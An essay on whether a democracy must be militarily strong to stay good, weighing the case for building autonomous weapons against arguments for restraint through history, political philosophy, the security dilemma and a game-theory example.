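# Must a nation be militarily strong to stay good? Security and restraint in the development of military AI

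## The argument for strength and the two objections to it

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from software that sorts intelligence reports to drones that find and strike targets. For democracies, it revives the old question of whether a nation must be militarily strong to stay good. Suppose a democracy can build a drone that picks its own targets after a soldier launches it. Its government believes a rival is building the same thing, but most of its citizens think such weapons are wrong. The government must either go against its citizens' moral judgment or risk one day facing the rival's drones with none of its own.

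The United States is close to this position. In a national poll by ARI, an American advocacy group, 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgement. According to The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’*, American officials are thinking about a possible major conflict with China and do not want to limit their ability to fight it.

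### The strength argument

The strength argument, the case for arming, has five premises. For now, a "good state" means one that governs itself by law and consent.

1. Some states would coerce others if they could.
2. A coerced state loses control of its laws, and so of the values those laws protect.
3. Weakness in a decisive military technology invites coercion.
4. AI is a decisive military technology.
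5. A good state ought to keep its values, and may do what keeping them requires.

Conclusion: a good state must build military AI.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical claims about how states behave and what a technology can do, and events could show them to be false. Premise 5 is moral, and it contains two claims that are easy to confuse. Someone may think a democracy's values are well worth keeping and still think there are things it may not do to keep them.

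Hardly anyone denies that some states would coerce others, but it is harder to say which ones, and on what evidence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He also grants that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a strange basis for arming America. Amodei's two claims are compatible, but the critic has a point, because the surveillance of Uyghurs is direct evidence of how a government treats people it already rules and weaker evidence of what it would do to other countries.

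Premises 2 and 3 are historical claims with a long literature behind them, but premise 4 is mostly a forecast. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, cites some of the bolder versions of it. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, has compared AI's effect on warfare to that of nuclear weapons, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that an AI arsenal could prevent a third world war. Carnegie itself is more cautious, concluding that AI already speeds up American targeting in Iran but that it is much less certain whether the US military can bring about a transformation soon, especially where AI has to work inside physical machines.

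Amodei considers two objections to the argument. The first is that nuclear weapons already protect a state from conquest. He is not sure they would continue to, since a very advanced AI might locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. A rival that used surveillance and propaganda might also never create a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. The second objection is that defences will improve along with weapons. Amodei answers that such defences would need AI of comparable power, and that a state that fell behind may never catch up, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

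Premise 3 requires a weakness that a rival could exploit, which is much worse than coming second. In the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026), a columnist who opposes autonomous weapons fairly states the other side's case that the United States must win the race or cease to be the world's superpower. But a country can lose that status and still control its laws, and most democracies have never been superpowers. Coming second leaves a country helpless only if a modest lead in AI grows into an overwhelming one, and no war has yet tested whether it does.

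### Two meanings of "good"

A state is good at home if it governs itself by law and consent, and good in war if it obeys moral and legal limits when it uses force. It can be one without the other. *Rules about LAWS*, a commentary in the Hindustan Times, notes that President Roosevelt asked European governments in September 1939 to renounce bombing civilians from the air, and that within six years the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United States held its elections on schedule throughout those years.

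The argument for strength is about whether a state can govern itself well at home, since a coerced state loses control of its laws. Most complaints about a drone that picks its own targets are about how a state behaves in war. Both sides could therefore well be right, because the weapon might protect a constitution and still be wrong to use.

The Examiner's columnist would not accept such a clean separation. The columnist recalls German soldiers late in the Second World War who hoped to be captured by the Americans rather than the Russians, and treats the reputation behind that hope as part of what the country is. If limits in war are among a state's values, premise 5 becomes harder to satisfy, because a weapon that breaks those limits cannot preserve all of those values.

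### From "be strong" to "build this weapon"

Even if all five premises are true, it does not follow that the democracy should build this particular drone. Strength has many sources, including allies, industry, conventional forces and good intelligence, and AI has many military uses in which a person still chooses the targets. Getting from "be strong" to "build this weapon" requires a further empirical premise, that without the weapon the state would be weak enough for a rival to coerce, whatever else it had. The columnist concedes that a country which refuses autonomous weapons may well lose ground, but a country can lose some ground and remain safe.

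Not every weapon adds to strength, so an armed force has its own reasons to want limits on what it builds. GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, warns that generative AI lacks reliable reasoning and spatial awareness. It judges the technology highly unsuitable for weapons but recommends strict testing over outright bans. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that does not regard autonomy as inherently unethical, makes a related point with two pieces of malicious software. Stuxnet, aimed at Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries by 2010, but its designers had built in safeguards that prevented collateral damage. The Russian worm NotPetya, which had no such safeguards, spread beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage.

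Amodei accepts the case for arming, but with limits. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He finds fully autonomous weapons harder to classify because they have legitimate defensive uses, and he asks for great caution and oversight, perhaps from branches of government other than the executive.

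### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Three drones show what this includes.

The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches the camera feed, chooses what to hit and fires. The aircraft may hold its own altitude, but the operator can still make all the decisions about targets and force, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet.

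A drone that steers itself still relies on a person to choose the target. The operator picks out a particular tank on the screen, and software then tracks the tank and guides the drone into it, even if the radio link fails.

A drone that selects its own target is an autonomous weapon. A soldier sends it towards an area with a description of what to look for, perhaps the outline and heat of an armoured vehicle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, calls this description a "target profile". The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits the profile. The soldier does not choose or know which vehicle it will hit, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon need not contain any AI.

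The line between steering and choosing is finer than the examples suggest. In September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, their chair explained that it covers a system that is given a class of targets and works out which to attack. This differs from a case where personnel have determined the targets themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. The chair added that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that normally flies to a target its operator picked would seem to count as autonomous if its software could also pick the target. People outside those talks use the term even more loosely, and Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers disagreement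 over it a serious gap in American policy.

Human control means enough human judgement over a use of force for a person to understand it, stop it and answer for it. States disagree about how much is enough. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Russia said human control was important but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods.

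A commander can control a weapon without approving every shot. The experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists other measures, such as limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a means of switching the weapon off in time. A drone that can attack only armoured vehicles, inside one marked square, for twenty minutes, leaves its commander with more control than one that roams a city for a day. A person who approves every strike may still have little control. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* makes it a condition that the user understand both the weapon and the place where it operates, and an operator with two seconds to press a button does not meet it. The paper suggests that such systems may have to run at human speed.

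Restraint is a state's decision not to build, field or use a weapon it could have, or to do so only within limits. It is unilateral when the state does not wait for its rivals to accept the same limit. In July 2026, three members of the US Congress proposed an example, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would forbid the American military to let an AI-enabled weapon carry out an intentionally lethal strike without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker. It would bind no other country. The United States would still have a very large arsenal, so this kind of restraint falls well short of disarmament.

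### The two objections

Arming may change a state for the worse. People worried about standing armies and military rule long before computers, but AI adds a new mechanism. Amodei observes that autocracies have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. With a drone army, a handful of officials could act without anyone else's cooperation, including against their own citizens. Amodei wants democracies to arm, but he compares them to an immune system, which sometimes attacks the body it protects. If this objection is correct, the strength argument fails at the step from strength to values, because arming protects the state from foreign coercion but lets its own government override its laws.

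The other objection is to teaching machines to kill at all. Some think it is wrong in itself. According to the ICRC, handing life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of those who use the weapon and the dignity of those it strikes. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Elke Schwarz (2026) understands responsibility as a relation between people, in which those affected by force count as humans and not as datapoints, and warns that a lawful weapon is not necessarily ethical. Others think the training is dangerous, including to whoever does it. The machine may fail in ways its makers did not foresee, or a model that has learned to kill on the battlefield may apply some of what it learned to its other work.

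Defenders of autonomous weapons also have a moral case. The Examiner's columnist quotes a co-founder of Anduril, who asks what is so moral about a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank, and a co-founder of the robot maker Foundation, who sees a moral imperative to send robots to war in place of soldiers. If autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians, refusing to use them would mean more civilian deaths. Jacob Scott, a US Army chaplain, argues in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, that when a machine kills, the act still rests on a human decision to use it, so the dilemma is not fundamentally new. His essay relies on figures from 2018. He wants the United States to be both strong and righteous.

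The columnist answers that judging whether someone is a civilian, or whether a harm is proportionate, absolutely requires a human being. A low error rate would not answer this objection, though it would answer much of GCSP's. The central question seems to be whether deciding to launch is the same as deciding to kill. Artillery crews also kill people they have never seen, so ignorance of the victim cannot be all that is wrong with launching an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon removes the person who judges, in the particular case, whether this is the sort of target the commander had in mind.

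### The security dilemma

Rivals react when a state builds up its military, so the strength argument is wrong to treat the danger they pose as fixed. In a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe, so it arms too. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes this pattern in military AI, in which faster information processing on one side pushes adversaries to develop the same capability, and the shorter decision times leave everyone less room for human judgement.

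Premise 1 requires a state that would coerce others, but in a security dilemma, two states that would both prefer to be left alone can still end up in an arms race if neither can be sure of the other. AI doesn't have to be decisive for this to happen, either. Paul Lushenko of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, quoted in The Week, thinks leaders of the major powers largely believe the winner of the AI race will dominate the world. If they do, they will act on that belief even if premise 4 is false.

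If the democracy builds the drone, it removes one weakness but gives its rival a reason to build more, so it could end up either more or less safe. Autonomous weapons make this problem worse because the feature that matters may lie in the software. Two drones can look identical even if only one waits for a person to choose the target, and a government that keeps a person in that role may have no easy way to prove it.

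## Do weak states lose their values, and do armed states keep them?

The strength argument depends on two historical premises, that weakness invites coercion and that a coerced state loses control of its laws. Both are far older than AI, and their defenders often begin with the example of the Greek island of Melos.

### Athens and Melos

In 416 BC Athens sent thirty-eight ships and more than three thousand soldiers to Melos, which wanted to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. The Greek historian Thucydides presents the negotiation as a dialogue. In it, the Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice, because "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must", and offer to let Melos keep its land if it pays tribute. The Melians refused, hoping that the gods and Sparta would help them, but Sparta sent nobody. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men they captured,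 sold the women and children into slavery and settled the island themselves.

Melos's weakness plainly invited coercion, but it is less clear what a weak state should learn from this. Melos could not have raised an army to match the Athenian empire, so it could not have followed advice to become strong. A reliable ally might have saved it, and so might submission, though it would have lost its independence by submitting.

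The story is also awkward for the view that strength keeps a state good. Athens was a democracy, at least for its male citizens, and it still carried out a massacre. By its envoys' own account, Athens' power left it less room for mercy, because it could not leave even a neutral island alone without its subjects taking this as a sign of weakness.

Athens itself is a better example of a state that lost its laws through defeat. In 404 BC, after destroying the Athenian fleet, Sparta backed thirty oligarchs who replaced the democracy, and the Athenians took about a year to restore it. But Athenian oligarchs had already overthrown the democracy in a coup in 411, after the city lost a huge force trying to conquer Sicily.

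### Good laws and good arms

Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine diplomat who wrote *The Prince* around 1513, claims that a state without good arms cannot have good laws, and concludes that a well-armed state has good laws. This does not follow, because arms could be necessary for good laws without being sufficient, and any well-armed tyranny is a counterexample. The strength argument needs only the claim that arms are necessary. Machiavelli asserts this without defending it, then sets the laws aside to discuss who should carry the arms.

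Machiavelli wants citizens, rather than hired soldiers, to carry a state's arms. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight the Venetians, and after beating them he joined them against Milan. The Swiss, by contrast, were completely armed and quite free. Machiavelli also thinks that a citizen would find it harder to seize power in a republic with its own arms than in one that depends on foreign soldiers.

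This partly answers the worry that arming endangers a state from within, but the answer depends on who the soldiers are. The drone army Amodei fears would belong to the state but contain no citizens, so it would be closer to Machiavelli's hired captains than to his armed Swiss.

Machiavelli is even more critical of states that borrow another ruler's troops. He argues that the borrowing state is ruined if those troops lose and becomes their captive if they win. He concludes in *The Prince* that no principality is secure without forces of its own. If he is right, small democracies cannot safely leave their defence to a larger one, as many now do.

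### Burckhardt's small states

Jacob Burckhardt, a nineteenth-century Swiss historian, held that power is evil by nature, whoever wields it. According to Mommsen's *The Neglected (III)* (1983), Burckhardt turned down Germany's foremost chair of history in 1872 and stayed in Basel. He favoured small political units and believed that great art and scholarship mostly appear while political and religious powers are declining. He thought the common people were as dangerous to culture as the state was.

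Still, he gave small states a civic purpose. Fleiner (1933), in *Tradition und Dogma*, quotes his view that they exist so that somewhere on earth the largest possible share of the population can be citizens in the full sense. Fleiner's account of Switzerland suggests that people become such citizens by helping to run their own communes and districts, which gets them used to public business and gives them public spirit. Burckhardt, in *Dissolution of the Jesuit Order*, adds that a small state has meaning only if it is a genuine republic.

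Burckhardt also feared what large states could do with technology. According to Liberty Fund's *Burckhardt’s Pessimistic Conservatism*, he expected ruthless demagogues to use mass politics to build a tyranny, with industry, science and technology as its instruments. He thought any institution that grew large enough would eventually want everyone to conform.

Burckhardt also rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the deed, which comes up whenever a state considers a terrible weapon. Harper's *Burckhardt on the Historical Might Have Been* (2007) reproduces a passage in which Burckhardt grants that we never know what would have happened otherwise, and that a worse oppressor might have taken the place of the one we got. He still says that no powerful person may use this excuse, because it could justify any crime.

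This does not entirely defeat the strength argument. A state that arms so that a rival cannot coerce it is claiming that its weapons will change what the rival can do. That is an argument from self-defence, and it may be a good one. But governments sometimes argue only that a weapon is coming anyway, so they may as well be the ones to build it, and Burckhardt's objection applies to them in full.

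### Weber's reply

The German sociologist Max Weber published "Between Two Laws", an open letter collected in his *Political Writings*, in a women's magazine in February 1916, during the First World War. He had Burckhardt's view of power in mind. He thought it was consistent for a Swiss to hold that view, but denied that a German could share it.

Weber's central term, *Machtstaat* or "power state", means a large nation organised as a great military power. He compares it with the Swiss, the Danes, the Dutch and the Norwegians, and insists that small nations are not worth less but have different obligations, and so different possibilities. He says certain virtues can grow only in communities that renounce political power. He lists the plain virtues of citizenship, some artistic values, and true democracy, which he says no great power state has ever achieved. He thinks the Swiss novelist Gottfried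 Keller could not have become the writer he was inside the "military encampment" that Germany was obliged to be.

Weber thinks a great power cannot live that way, because it can affect who shapes the world's culture. He says Germany had an "accursed duty" to resist a division of world power between Russian officials and English-speaking society. If Germany let that happen without a struggle, future generations would blame the Germans rather than the Danes, because the Germans could have done something about it.

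Weber adds that Germany could not simply opt out. Switzerland stands in nobody's way, but a great power obstructs the plans of others just by existing. He thought Austria had less urge to expand than any other great power and was nevertheless the most threatened. With heavy irony, he suggests that Germany could dissolve itself into small, harmless cantons, devote itself to the arts, and wait to see how long its neighbours would allow that to continue.

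Weber replies separately to pacifists who cite the Gospels. He thinks the Gospels oppose every law of the social world, including the economic competition that supports anyone with investment income. A person who follows the Gospels must therefore give up nearly everything, as Tolstoy did. Anyone unwilling to do that is subject to the laws of this world, which include the possibility of war. Such a person has to choose between sets of values that are each legitimate, and any choice will violate one of them.

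Weber defends national strength, but not the strength argument, which recommends arms as the way for a good state to stay good. He thinks a great power gives up some kinds of goodness by being one, including true democracy, but has a duty to be one anyway. He accepts most of what critics of arming say about its effect on a state, but denies that this settles what the state should do.

His argument has several weaknesses. The duty he describes applies to any great power that values its own culture, and a Russian official could have written the same letter about Russia, so his argument cannot show why a *good* state in particular should be strong. His picture of Austria is also generous, since Austria had annexed Bosnia in 1908 and its attack on Serbia opened the war. He also predicted that a German defeat would immediately expose Switzerland to Italian ambitions for annexation, but Italy annexed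 no part of Switzerland after Germany lost.

The Second World War was a harsher test of Weber's division of labour between large and small nations. In 1940 Germany, his own country, invaded three of his four examples, Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands, all of them neutral. Switzerland, which had mobilised a large citizen army, escaped invasion, though its mountains and its usefulness to the German economy probably helped. The three occupied countries recovered their constitutions in 1945 because other countries' armies defeated Germany. Weber was therefore right that small nations could cultivate their virtues only while some larger power allowed it.

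Palonen (2017), in *Rethinking the Westphalian Order During WW I*, offers a milder reading of Weber. Drawing on two of Weber's other wartime and post-war essays, Palonen questions the usual picture of him as a German nationalist and presents him as a defender of the balance between great powers. On this reading, the world needs several strong states that check one another, but most states would still be free to live as Switzerland does, without being great powers.

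### Niebuhr against pacifism

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, a former pacifist, reached a conclusion similar to Weber's, but from a concern for justice rather than national duty. In "Why the Christian Church Is Not Pacifist" (1940), he agrees with Weber that Jesus taught an absolute ethic of non-resistance that cannot serve as government policy. Niebuhr respects religious communities, such as the Mennonites, that accept this and withdraw from politics, but he criticizes pacifists who promise that non-violence will also work as a policy. Experience, he says, does not support their optimistic view of human nature. He argues that since people will exploit those who cannot resist them, justice needs a balance of power, and that someone who refuses every war ends up preferring tyranny.

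Niebuhr did not think this made strong nations good. In *The Irony of American History* (1952), written when the United States already had nuclear weapons, he argued that the country had to use its power but should never believe it was acting without self-interest.

This argument against refusing all force is hard to answer. It does not apply to a state that keeps an army but refuses autonomous weapons, unless that refusal would upset the balance of power.

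### What armies do to the states that keep them

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that standing armies are themselves a cause of war and that states should in time abolish them. He thought that a state whose army is always ready to fight threatens its neighbours, who enlarge their own armies in a competition without natural limit. Peace eventually costs more than a short war would, and governments attack to end the expense. Kant also objected to paying men to kill or be killed, because a state that does so uses them as machines and tools. He accepted citizens training from time to time to defend their country.

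Autonomous weapons would weaken one of these complaints, since a state that sends machines in place of soldiers no longer uses the soldiers as tools. Kant's point about competition and the appeal of his citizen militia would both remain. His militia is close to what Machiavelli admired in the Swiss and what Weber calls Switzerland's "sturdy militia". None of these three writers thought Switzerland was unarmed, and it is a poor example for anyone who thinks a good state should have no arms.

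In "The Garrison State" (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described what a permanently threatened society might become. Specialists in violence would replace businessmen as the most powerful group. He thought air power made this more likely, because bombing exposes civilians to the dangers of the front and gives everyone a reason to accept military direction. The new rulers would be skilled managers and propagandists as well as soldiers. They would keep the language of democracy while making elections meaningless, make everyone work, and use the fear of war to hold the system together. Lasswell presented this as a possibility that the friends of democracy should try to prevent.

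Twenty years later, President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave a milder version of the same warning. In his farewell address of January 1961, he said that the United States had built a permanent arms industry for the first time, that three and a half million people worked in the defence establishment, and that military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations. He asked citizens to guard against the "unwarranted influence" of the military-industrial complex. Eisenhower thought that following the strength argument was dangerous even though he accepted it, and in the same speech he called for arms strong enough that no aggressor would dare attack.

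Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, argues in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that the United States did not become a garrison state, in large part because of its institutions. He follows the early Cold War disputes over taxes, conscription, industrial planning and weapons production, in which officials who wanted a stronger central state repeatedly met resistance from a divided government, organised interests and a public suspicious of state power. Congress never adopted the universal military training that President Truman wanted. Defence spending fell from about 14 percent of national output in 1953 to under 5 percent in the late 1970s, and conscription ended in 1973. On Friedberg's account, these limits also helped the United States to outlast the Soviet Union, which had far fewer of them.

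This is good evidence that a democracy can arm heavily for decades and still change its government by election. But the United States is only one country, with an old constitution and two oceans between it and its enemies. Its record was also mixed, since in the same decades the FBI secretly harassed civil rights leaders and anti-war groups, and loyalty investigations cost many people their jobs.

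Two parts of Friedberg's explanation make it harder to use in defence of arming. American suspicion of the state pushed weapons production away from government arsenals and towards private companies, so the resistance that prevented a garrison state also helped to create the industry that worried Eisenhower. The same suspicion also encouraged reliance on nuclear weapons, which needed fewer soldiers and less money than a huge conventional army. The United States therefore stayed freer at home partly by threatening to destroy Soviet cities, which was a serious moral compromise if being good includes conduct in war.

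Many armies have threatened their own governments more directly than the American army has. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. These include attempts by civilian elites within the state, and many of the leaders overthrown were dictators, so the total doesn't show how many democracies soldiers overthrew. Still, coups are a common way for governments to fall, and a government that worries only about foreign armies overlooks them.

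### How often other states destroy them

Foreign conquest used to be a serious risk for states. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By that definition, 66 of the 207 states in her data from 1816 to 2000 died, 50 of them violently. Comparing these with the states that survived, she found that states lying between two rivals were in particular danger. Each rival feared that the other would take them first, a form of the security dilemma in which the victim is a third country.

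Almost all of the violent state deaths came before 1945. Weak states did not become strong after that, and decolonisation added dozens more of them. Fazal attributes the decline mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported. Nuclear weapons and the growth of trade may also have contributed, but the effects are hard to separate because all three arrived within a few decades of each other. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out the following year. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had given up the nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s, has strained the norm much more.

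These figures seem to count strongly against the claim that a weak state cannot survive, though the norm may itself depend on somebody's strength, as it did in Kuwait. Survival is also a low standard, because a state can keep its seat at the United Nations while a stronger state decides who governs it. Fazal argues that once powerful states could no longer easily annex other countries, they more often replaced those countries' leaders. Soviet troops did this in Hungary in 1956, and the United States helped to overthrow an elected president in Guatemala in 1954. Neither country died in Fazal's sense, but both lost control over who made their laws. The premise that weakness invites coercion therefore holds up better after 1945 than the count of dead states suggests.

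### Whose strength matters

If a great power can choose another country's government, it matters a lot which countries hold that power. Two political scientists have tested this using data that covers long periods.

In "Democracy, Development, and the International System" (2011), Carles Boix used records going back to the early nineteenth century to study when economic growth leads to democracy. He found that richer countries were more likely to be democratic, but that growth did less for democracy when authoritarian powers dominated the international order. After 1815, for instance, the conservative monarchies of Europe intervened against liberal revolutions, and Austrian troops ended constitutional government in Naples in 1821. But democratic great powers did not always support democracy abroad. During the Cold War, the United States often preferred a friendly dictator to an elected government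 that might side with the Soviet Union.

Seva Gunitsky's "From Shocks to Waves" (2014) compares sudden shifts in the relative power of the leading states during the twentieth century with changes in how other countries governed themselves. The shifts were correlated with waves of democracy, fascism and communism, even after he controlled for conditions inside each country and the influence of neighbours. Democracies multiplied after the First World War and again after the Soviet collapse. Fascism spread in the 1930s, as Germany recovered from the Depression faster than its democratic rivals, and communism spread after the Soviet victory in 1945.

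Gunitsky gives three reasons for the pattern. Rising powers impose their system by force, they win clients through trade and aid, and they attract imitators because their system appears to work. Only the first is directly military. German factories and American unemployment could persuade a country's politicians that fascism was the future without an invasion. A democracy may therefore protect its values as much by avoiding a depression as by buying weapons. Gunitsky also has only a handful of great shocks to study, and their effects are hard to separate from those of other events in the same years. His results make it hard to believe that the balance of power is irrelevant to democracy, but they don't show how much military strength a democracy needs.

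After Germany's defeat in 1945, both halves of the country were at the mercy of foreign armies. The western half became a stable democracy under American, British and French occupation, while the eastern half became a communist dictatorship under Soviet occupation. The values each half lived by depended far more on who occupied it than on its powerlessness.

### Costa Rica and the free-rider objection

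Costa Rica is the usual example of a good state without an army. José Figueres won a short civil war there in 1948 and abolished the army that December. The 1949 constitution forbids a permanent army but lets the country raise forces for national defence or under an agreement among the American states. Since then Costa Rica has held regular elections, while most of its Central American neighbours went through coups, military rule or civil war.

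The lack of an army probably helped Costa Rica stay democratic, since no general could use one to seize power. It is hard to tell how much it helped, because Costa Rica already had a stronger record of elected government than its neighbours before 1948, and a country used to civilian rule may be more willing to give up its army.

Costa Rica also had outside help. It had joined the Rio Treaty, under which the states of the Americas promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Within days of the army's abolition, armed exiles crossed the border from Nicaragua. Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States, which investigated and put pressure on Nicaragua. Exiles invaded again in January 1955, and this time the United States also sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each.

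The free-rider objection is that a weak state may be safe only because another state is armed. Costa Rica has managed without its own army, but this doesn't show that it could have managed if no other country had one. The objection is correct, and it means Costa Rica can't be a model for every good state, because if every democracy relied on another for protection, none would be protected.

Costa Rica kept its laws for more than seventy years without military strength, and that one case is enough to refute the claim that *every* good state must be strong. Machiavelli would reply that Costa Rica had become its protector's captive. He would be partly right, because dependence exposed the country to American pressure, but it could still refuse. In the 1980s the Reagan administration pressed Costa Rica to help the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and the rebels got a secret airstrip on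 Costa Rican soil. President Óscar Arias stopped its use after he took office in 1986 and went on to promote a peace plan that Washington disliked.

The evidence fits a weaker claim much better, that *some* well-disposed state or group of states must be strong enough to stop aggressors. Kuwait, the occupied democracies of 1945, Costa Rica, and Boix's and Gunitsky's results all support it. It is still not certain, because nobody has observed a modern world in which all the well-disposed states were weak. It also implies a much greater burden for some countries than for others. A Costa Rican government can reasonably rely on a larger ally to stop aggressors, but an American government has no larger ally, and this is the part of Weber's argument that holds up best.

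The strength a protector needs depends on the aggressor. In 1955, diplomats and four old propeller planes were enough to protect Costa Rica. They would not be enough against a large AI arsenal, but we cannot tell from the history of conquest what would be enough.

If a few strong states protect the rest, the effects of arming on those few also matter more. In 1954 the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, and seven months later it came to the aid of Costa Rica's. It treated the two governments differently largely because of how it saw them, and neither Guatemalans nor Costa Ricans had a vote on US policy.

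## How an arms race changes the price of restraint

A large democracy with no stronger ally has to decide which weapons to build, and its rivals respond to what it decides. The risk it takes by refusing a weapon therefore depends partly on how they respond, and each side has to guess what the other will do.

### Jervis's security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, is the standard account of the problem. Jervis contrasts states with householders, who can bar their windows without threatening their neighbours, whereas a state's defences often threaten other states. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw the threat a German fleet would pose to Britain but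 not the threat Britain's navy posed to Germany. He told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

Governments make the problem worse when they assume that their good intentions are obvious. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation that saw the NATO treaty as a threat should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. This reasoning treats a rival's complaint almost as an admission of guilt. Jervis thinks that two states that both want to preserve the status quo can drift into needless conflict this way.

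He also describes the opposite mistake, which British leaders made in the 1930s. Partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War, they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. A government that understands the security dilemma still has to work out whether its rival is frightened or greedy, and an arms build-up can look much the same either way.

### The four worlds, and where military AI belongs

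How badly the dilemma bites depends, for Jervis, on two things. One is whether it is easier to attack or to defend, meaning whether a state can destroy the other side's army and take its land more easily than it can hold its own. The other is whether outsiders can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Together they give four possible worlds:

- Attack is easier, and nobody can tell the arms apart. Jervis calls this "doubly dangerous", because a peaceful state has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor and has good reason to strike first.
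- Defence is easier, but nobody can tell the arms apart. The dilemma remains in a milder form. Jervis thinks most of history has looked like this.
- Attack is easier, but the arms look different. A peaceful state can buy weapons that threaten nobody, and it gets a warning when a neighbour does otherwise, though an aggressor may still win.
- Defence is easier, and the arms look different. States that want to be left alone have little to fear from one another.

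In 1914, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage, but European governments believed that attackers had the advantage. Jervis remarks that if they had known the truth, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

Most military AI cannot be clearly classed as offensive or defensive. A drone that recognises armoured vehicles can do so on either side of a border, and software that sorts intelligence reports is as useful for planning an invasion as for repelling one. One exception is a short-range gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a ship, since it cannot be used to seize territory.

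Whether AI favours attack is less clear, and the answer probably differs between weapons. Cheap drones that find and hit whatever moves in the open should help defenders by making it harder for an army to advance. But they can also cost much less than the missiles that shoot them down, which helps whoever wants to bombard a city. Cyberattacks tend to work best as a surprise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects fears about more advanced AI that are similar to Amodei's about submarines, including that it might build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The paper also reports the doubts of the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superhuman AI devised them.

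Today's battlefield AI seems to belong in the second world, where the dilemma is real but tolerable, though governments could still behave as if they were in the first. Jervis describes how early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the advantage of defence, and how later studies cast doubt on this. Those analysts had a finished war to study, so governments guessing about AI before a major war has tested it could easily be wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make a state quick to shoot in a crisis.

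### A worked example

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to build an autonomous weapon, and neither knows what the other will choose. One of them assigns a score of 4 if neither builds, 3 if only it builds, 2 if both build, and 0 if only the other builds. The numbers are invented, but their order is the one Jervis takes from Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag, which they prefer to a rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that the others will chase a rabbit does better to chase one too.

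Let *p* be the chance that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, since it scores 4 if the rival also shows restraint and 0 if the rival builds. Building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as building when 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3. This government prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, but it will build if it thinks its rival is only 60 percent likely to show restraint.

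The table shows what happens when one of the scores changes.

| Situation | Both restrain | Build alone | Both build | Restrain alone | Restraint pays if *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Building alone is worth more | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | never |
| The same, with a moral cost of 1.5 for building | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| First game, with early detection | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1/3 |

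In the second row, building is worth 2 + 3*p* and restraint is worth 4*p*. Restraint would be worth at least as much as building only if *p* were 2 or more, but a probability cannot exceed 1. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by building, whether or not the other builds, so both build and score 2, although both would score 4 if neither built.

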